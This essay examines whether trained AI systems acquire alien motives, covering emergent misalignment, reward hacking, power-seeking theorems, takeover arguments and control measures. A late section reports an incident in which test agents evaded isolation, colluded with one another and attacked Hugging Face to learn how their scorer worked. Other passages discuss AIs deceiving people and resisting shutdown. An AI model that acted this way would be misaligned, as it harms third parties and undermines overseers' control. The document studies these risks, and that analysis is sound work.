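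Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's conduct broadly, fits this account. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without saying so. The trained model behaved badly even in conversations that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

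The same code suggests a saboteur in one case and an obliging teacher in the other, which would explain why the wording of the request mattered so much. The 6,000 pieces of faulty code could not have taught the model what villains believe about human slavery. The model must have known that already, and the training made a character with those beliefs more prominent, which is the kind of adjustment Byrnes described. The change can also be easy to reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour.

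These results support the shared-data objection but offer developers little comfort. When training went wrong, the model acted like a type of character that readers would recognise at once, which the size argument gives no reason to expect. But it also acted badly, after a narrow change that many people would not have expected to affect its character.

### Pressures that no human had

*The space of minds*, a 2025 essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives reasons to expect motives outside the human range. Karpathy agrees that the space of intelligences is large and animals occupy a small part of it, but he bases his expectations on what has shaped each kind of mind. Natural selection gave animals drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction, and made social animals pay close attention to each other. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text.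 Developers then use reinforcement learning on sets of problems, which Karpathy thinks gives models an urge to guess what the task is really testing in order to collect the reward. Companies also choose the versions that keep more users coming back, which he thinks makes models crave approval.

He offers no experiments, but this is still a better kind of argument than counting, because he identifies particular pressures and predicts particular motives. Those motives are not completely foreign to humans, since students try to guess what the examiner wants and plenty of people crave approval. But a mind would be strange if these drives were strong and the fear of death, say, was present only as an imitation.

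Reinforcement learning can also favour a simple substitute for a human value over the value itself. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how this could happen, using a result from the theory of Bayesian learning. Let L be a solution's average error per example and λ a measure of its complexity. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds favouring a simple solution over the intended one is approximately

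n(L_intended − L_simple) + (λ_intended − λ_simple) ln n

Suppose a robot's owner wants it to make people happy, and "make people smile" is a simpler rule that fits the examples slightly worse. If the simple rule's error is higher by 0.001 per example and its complexity is lower by 10, it is favoured until there are about 117,000 examples, after which the intended rule is favoured. But if smiling and happiness always go together in the examples, the errors are equal and the first term is zero. More data of the same kind then strengthens the preference for the simple rule.

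The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat its application to gradient descent as a hypothesis. The formula does show that training on human data can leave a model with an inhuman motive if that motive is simpler than the human one and fits the data well enough.

The amount of reinforcement learning that developers use therefore matters. Suppose a model makes ten million attempts at tasks and each is marked pass or fail. The marks carry at most ten million bits, which is a tiny fraction of the 400 trillion that Byrnes assumed for pretraining but more than the six million at the top of the range of estimates for human drives. So we can't infer that the model's motives will stay close to those in the text just because reinforcement learning supplies a small share of the bits.

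The evidence on whether more reinforcement learning weakens the narrowing is mostly indirect. Murthy and colleagues found that training on feedback made models more uniform, but this doesn't show whether it made them less like people. Rewards produced the habit of answering "A", but Mishra and colleagues had designed the training to make that habit possible. Anthropic is itself unsure how well the persona account will hold as post-training increases.

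In a more direct test, researchers would give several copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. They would then offer each copy and a varied group of people the same large set of choices, with real consequences inside a simulated environment where possible. If copies with more training made choices steadily further outside the human range, the narrowing would be wearing off. Copies with equal amounts of training on unrelated tasks would help show whether the reward or the extra training was responsible.

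The result might well be a mixture of human and alien motives. Suppose a third robot factory starts from human data, so that each of a robot's 20 drives has a 95% chance of being human-like. Reinforcement learning then replaces three of them with drives whose triggers are effectively random. The chance that all 20 are human-like falls from 36% to about one in 40,000, but the chance that most are human-like stays above 99.99%. Most people would recognise such a robot's motives most of the time, but would be surprised when one of the three new drives determined what it did.

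## Judging whether an alien motive is a dangerous one

We can't judge how harmful a drive is from how alien it is. A robot with 17 human-like drives and three random ones might, as one of the random ones, like seeing a bright patch in the upper left corner of its camera image. It could satisfy that same drive harmlessly by turning towards a lamp, or it could burn the house down by setting fire to the curtains.

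For the same reason, even an exact count of alien systems would not give the probability of harm, which is

P(harm) = P(alien) × P(harm if alien) + P(not alien) × P(harm if not alien)

The size argument concerns only the probability that an AI's motives are alien. If one AI in 1,000 does serious harm whether or not its motives are alien, the probability of harm is 0.1% even if every AI has alien motives. Inferring danger from the size of mind-space therefore also requires the premise that alien motives in a capable system usually lead to harm.

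### When one value is missing

Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile would support this premise. In an essay on whether AIs will be too alien to be safe, Carlsmith states the claim precisely: the best long-term outcome by a slightly wrong standard is likely to be roughly worthless by the right standard.

Suppose a robot divides its owner's nine free hours between company, music and rest. The true value of the day is the hours of each multiplied together, so the best plan gives three hours to each and is worth 27. If the robot's drive description leaves out rest, the robot multiplies only the hours of company and music. It then gives 4.5 hours to each and none to rest, which makes the true value of the day zero.

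The plan loses all its value only because the robot is thorough and the values multiply. If the robot could move only half an hour away from the usual plan, the value would fall to about 26.4. If each activity instead added the square root of its hours to the total, the plan without rest would keep 82% of the best plan's value. Yudkowsky's example of boredom suggests that some human values multiply, since even a perfect moment loses most of its worth if it repeats forever, but nobody has shown that all human values do.

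In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace replies that human values occupy a region rather than a single point, since people would probably still disagree after long reflection. An AI whose values fell inside that region would do no worse, on average, than some other person left in charge. Carlsmith similarly notes that the usual theoretical arguments for fragility also imply that slight psychological differences between humans would lead to disaster. He allows that AIs may differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

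These replies help with near misses, but the size argument is about AIs far outside the human range. Yudkowsky no longer relies much on near misses either. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current methods are too crude to come that close. He expects an AI to get parts of human value roughly right in training and then pursue them to extremes that nobody intended.

### Different aims that call for the same means

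Some means, such as survival and resources, help with a wide range of final goals. For example, a robot that likes gravel and a robot that likes laughter both need to stay switched on to achieve their aims. Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue these means, a pattern he called instrumental convergence. If so, almost any motive could give an AI a reason to resist people who might stop it.

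This applies to familiar motives as well. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover also covers an AI with perfect long-term values, because it could do more good if nobody could interfere. Instrumental convergence therefore raises both probabilities of harm in the formula and makes it less important whether the motive is alien.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people infer too much from the usefulness of power. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many AIs would seek power, and that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that power would be useful to them.

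### What the power-seeking theorem counts

Turner, Smith and colleagues formalized part of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). In their model, a system moves between states by taking actions, a reward function scores each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They proved that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions.

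Here is a small case with three lasting outcomes. A robot stands in a hall. If it goes left, it reaches a switch that turns it off for good. If it goes right, it can settle permanently in either the kitchen or the garden. Only its average reward in the long run counts, so it should go wherever the best lasting outcome is. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the outcomes:

| Off | Kitchen | Garden | Best direction |
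| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | right |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six assignments. If the door on the right led to 99 places instead of two, switching off would be best in only one assignment out of 100.

The word "most" in the theorem refers to the ways of reassigning the same rewards among the states, each counted once. For any reward function, at least as many of these reassignments favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller. The proof requires a symmetry in which relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. In the example, swapping "off" and "kitchen" is enough.

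Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average reward an optimal policy could get from there across many reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, because that is the average of one such number. Being able to choose between the kitchen and the garden has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

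The theorem does not establish how likely a developer is to produce each reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reassignments may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, though real systems are rarely optimal.

Thorstad shows that the theorem's prediction depends heavily on which states are listed. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, it contains ten of the robot's 12 lasting outcomes, and going left is best for five-sixths of reward assignments. If the theorem predicts behaviour, developers could make AIs safe by building them a Dreamland. But if a clever AI would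 see that all the dreams are much the same, counting states is not a good guide to what it would do. Bertrand's chord paradox raises the same problem for the principle of indifference.

He also doubts that reassigned values are real possibilities. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a valid reward function, but he could not easily have grown up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of bad reassignments but hardly affects his chance of becoming a criminal.

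Turner now harshly criticizes such arguments. Posting online as TurnTrout, he calls himself an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them, and he regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking. He still worries that people will give AIs large-scale projects, that competition will push people to automate decisions, and that governments will misuse AI.

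The other paper, by Turner and Tadepalli (2022), covers systems that are not optimal. It requires only that a system be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its target can redirect it to different outcomes. TurnTrout explains that some systems that settle for a good enough plan meet this condition, and elsewhere says this version has at least a chance of applying to realistic training. But this version still counts targets, so a forecast would need evidence about which targets training produces.

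### From strange drives to catastrophe

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. They mainly compare training to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who like ice cream and use condoms. They expect an AI's drives to lead to outcomes its developers never intended as it gains new abilities. At least one drive will probably be open-ended, so that more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little more. In their view, a sufficiently powerful AI will then take over, and humans will die as a side effect. Developers could not correct the mistake afterwards, so their methods would have to work the first time.

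The step about open-ended drives depends on how many drives the robot has. If each drive has a 10% chance of being open-ended, independently of the others, a robot with 20 drives has an 88% chance of having at least one open-ended drive, while a robot with a single drive has a 10% chance, however alien that drive is. Carlsmith points out that the book does not establish that an AI will have so many drives. Some people instead fear an AI fixated on one strange version of reward.

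Carlsmith also denies that one open-ended drive determines what an AI does. An AI might want power but dislike the available ways of getting it, fear the consequences of failing, or be content with what it already has. The book assumes that a takeover would be so easy that even a slight benefit would make it worthwhile. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor assumption for AIs of intermediate ability, especially when people restrict what those AIs can do.

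The book's online appendix lists cases that supposedly fit the theory of alien drives, including AIs that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered users and praised Hitler. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that all of these behaviours are recognisably human, so the list better supports a theory of human drives. They published the essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, which critics accuse of endangering the world.

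They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can influence a brain only through the genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network directly, so they compare it to the way people learn. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest, for example, will probably condemn it too. They conclude that training data should predict an AI's motives fairly well.

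Barnett and colleagues' point about the list seems right, but it is a better argument against calling the motives alien than against calling them dangerous. One reader of the essay made this objection, arguing that a single superintelligent human could cause a disaster through selfish preferences alone. Another of their comparisons is weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to a chatbot's friendliness because training continued until the chatbot sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same suspicion would apply to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about other humans, and the dispute is about whether that knowledge carries over to AIs.

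Carlsmith interprets the evidence in a way that falls between these two views. He finds some AI reasoning creepy and expects a better understanding of current systems would reveal strange motives. But when AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons humans can understand, such as finishing a task. He also thinks that people who treat each disturbing incident as evidence of danger should treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence of safety.

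### Motives that are good enough

Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, argues that an AI with strange motives can still be safe, as long as it behaves acceptably in the situations it actually meets, with the options it has there.

He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that leads to the same behaviour in training. If honesty stops the first AI from seizing power, schmonesty may well stop the second, because the two concepts can agree in the cases that matter even if they differ in some far-fetched ones. Two people can also disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both be honest.

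Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, yet they label most new photographs correctly. A classifier would need a much more accurate concept of a cat to find the most catlike picture possible. Rejecting dangerous actions is more like labelling photographs, because the AI uses its concept of honesty to rule options out and doesn't try to maximise honesty. Such an AI will not lie today even to prevent itself from telling five lies tomorrow.

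But the AI's other goals may drive it to search for exceptions. Suppose that a robot's aversion to harmful plans fails to block one harmful plan in 1,000. If the robot considers 50 such plans, the aversion has a 95% chance of blocking them all. If it considers a million, about 1,000 will get through, and it can choose the one that best serves its other goals. AI safety researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour, and Carlsmith regards it as one of the biggest obstacles to his approach. The aversion also has to be strong enough to outweigh the robot's other drives, but not so strong that the robot becomes too cautious to be useful.

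Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to constantly face unfamiliar situations, because it will have so many new options. Carlsmith answers that developers might train and test an AI at its final level of ability before giving it dangerous options. He concedes that alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that testing could fail if the AI hid its aims.

### Familiar motives that did harm

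Thorstad repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI with the very human aim of curing cancer gives everyone alive a tumour so that it can test treatments faster. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons. He takes such answers as a sign that models with a good understanding of morality are less likely to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the harm.

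An incident in July 2026 weakens that inference. OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks when many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, which evaluates AI systems, examines about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

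OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Many had tasks that, by mistake, were impossible. They had worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

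The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But one agent, which a reader of the report pointed out on LessWrong, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

People understand wanting to pass a test, wondering how it will be marked and wanting to help friends. Karpathy had already suggested that reinforcement learning gives models an urge to guess what a task is really testing. The strength of the motive is less familiar, since few students would break into a company to find out how an exam is marked. But explaining why the agents did it doesn't require a theory of alien drives.

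The incident also resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, because agents with many different tasks sought the same information and access. It does not show that the agents wanted power over humanity. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They had to rely on often unreliable AI tools for much of the analysis, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal all its motives. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

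Barnett and colleagues had listed reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by unintended means, among the most plausible risks from AI. The attack fits that assessment. It also fits Carlsmith's account of what safety requires, because the agents understood that the attack was wrong but most were not averse enough to refuse.

### Exact matches and broad classes

The size argument matters more in practice the more precise an AI's motives have to be. The most demanding plan is to build what Yudkowsky calls a Sovereign, an AI that shapes the whole future according to its own values and accepts no correction. If human value is as fragile as he thinks, those values have to be exactly right. In the toy language, that means picking one robot out of about 10^78, which takes about 259 bits of information. The size argument is a serious objection to this plan unless training can supply all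 that information.

Carlsmith recommends building AIs that follow instructions and allow people to correct them or switch them off. Many different motives could produce this behaviour. Suppose a robot is acceptable if one of its 20 drives is an aversion to stopping people from switching it off, with a strength in the top quarter of the scale. About one robot in 410 meets this condition by chance, which makes roughly 2 × 10^75 robots acceptable. Developers therefore need to supply only about nine bits of information to get one. Doubling the number of triggers in the language would add 20 bits to the information needed for an exact match, but only one bit to the information needed for an acceptable robot.

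A real AI would need more than one such drive, because it could interfere with its off switch indirectly or do harm in other ways. Requiring ten specific drives of that strength would take about 91 bits, far fewer than 259, so the number of possible alien drives matters much less to this plan. Developers have to worry more about whether the required drives will keep working in new situations and outweigh the others. The aversion to wrongdoing failed to do this in most of the agents that had the chance to attack Hugging Face.

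Copying human drives into a machine would not require an exact match, only a result within the human range. That might be enough to avoid alien motives, but the human range includes tyrants and swindlers. Developers who took this approach would still have to decide how much power to give the machine.

Other approaches depend even less on what an AI wants. Developers can deny it access to dangerous tools, or give it tasks that end before seizing power could benefit it. Carlsmith suggests using AIs with such short-term aims to watch other AIs for suspicious behaviour. A robot that values gravel above everything else can do little harm while it is securely locked in a room with no gravel.

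Locks and aversions both become less reliable as an AI gets better at finding ways around them. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, and thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to restrain a superintelligent one. He wants people to use these intermediate AIs to help find a way to build superintelligence without depending on such drives.
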